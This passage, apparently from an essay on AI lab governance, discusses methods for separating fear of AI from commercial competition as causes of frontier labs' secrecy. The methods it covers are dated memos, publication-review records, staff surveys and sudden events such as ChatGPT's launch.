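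This loop makes it hard for researchers to isolate one cause. Suppose fear of the technology helps a lab raise money, and the money makes the lab more secretive. Comparing only labs that have raised the same amount would hide this effect, and researchers might wrongly conclude that fear doesn't affect secrecy. If they ignore money, they can make the opposite mistake and attribute to fear changes that any rich company might have made. Statistics can't help much, because there are only a handful of frontier labs and they copy each other.

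Asking about a single decision is more practical. If a lab withheld a result, for example, would it still have done so if no competitor could use the result, or if the result were harmless?

### Evidence that could separate the causes

Internal memos can help answer those questions if their dates show that people wrote them before the decision, rather than afterwards to defend it. Sutskever's email meets that condition, but researchers would need the whole discussion, including messages neither side in a lawsuit wanted to show.

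Records of publication reviews would be more useful still. Reviewers could score each paper for danger and for commercial value, and the most informative papers would score high on only one. If a lab mostly blocks papers that are valuable but harmless, it is protecting its business. If it also blocks dangerous papers with little commercial value, fear is independently affecting its decisions. It would also help to know whether the lab releases papers once they lose their commercial value.

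Surveying the same staff every year could measure their beliefs directly, if the surveys included separate questions about when AGI will arrive, how dangerous it will be and how worried staff are about competitors. By early 2020, OpenAI's staff were voting every year on when AGI would arrive, so some of this data may already exist.

Sudden events can also help separate the causes when they change one much more than the others. ChatGPT's success mainly changed the competition, and Google responded by publishing less. The Hugging Face hack mainly changed how dangerous OpenAI's models looked, and OpenAI responded by tightening its security and slowing its training. Two events are far too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that competition may have more influence on what labs publish, and fear more on how they train and test their models.

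Embedded evaluators such as METR are well placed to ask for these records. A lab could let them publish how many papers it blocked for each reason without revealing the papers' contents.
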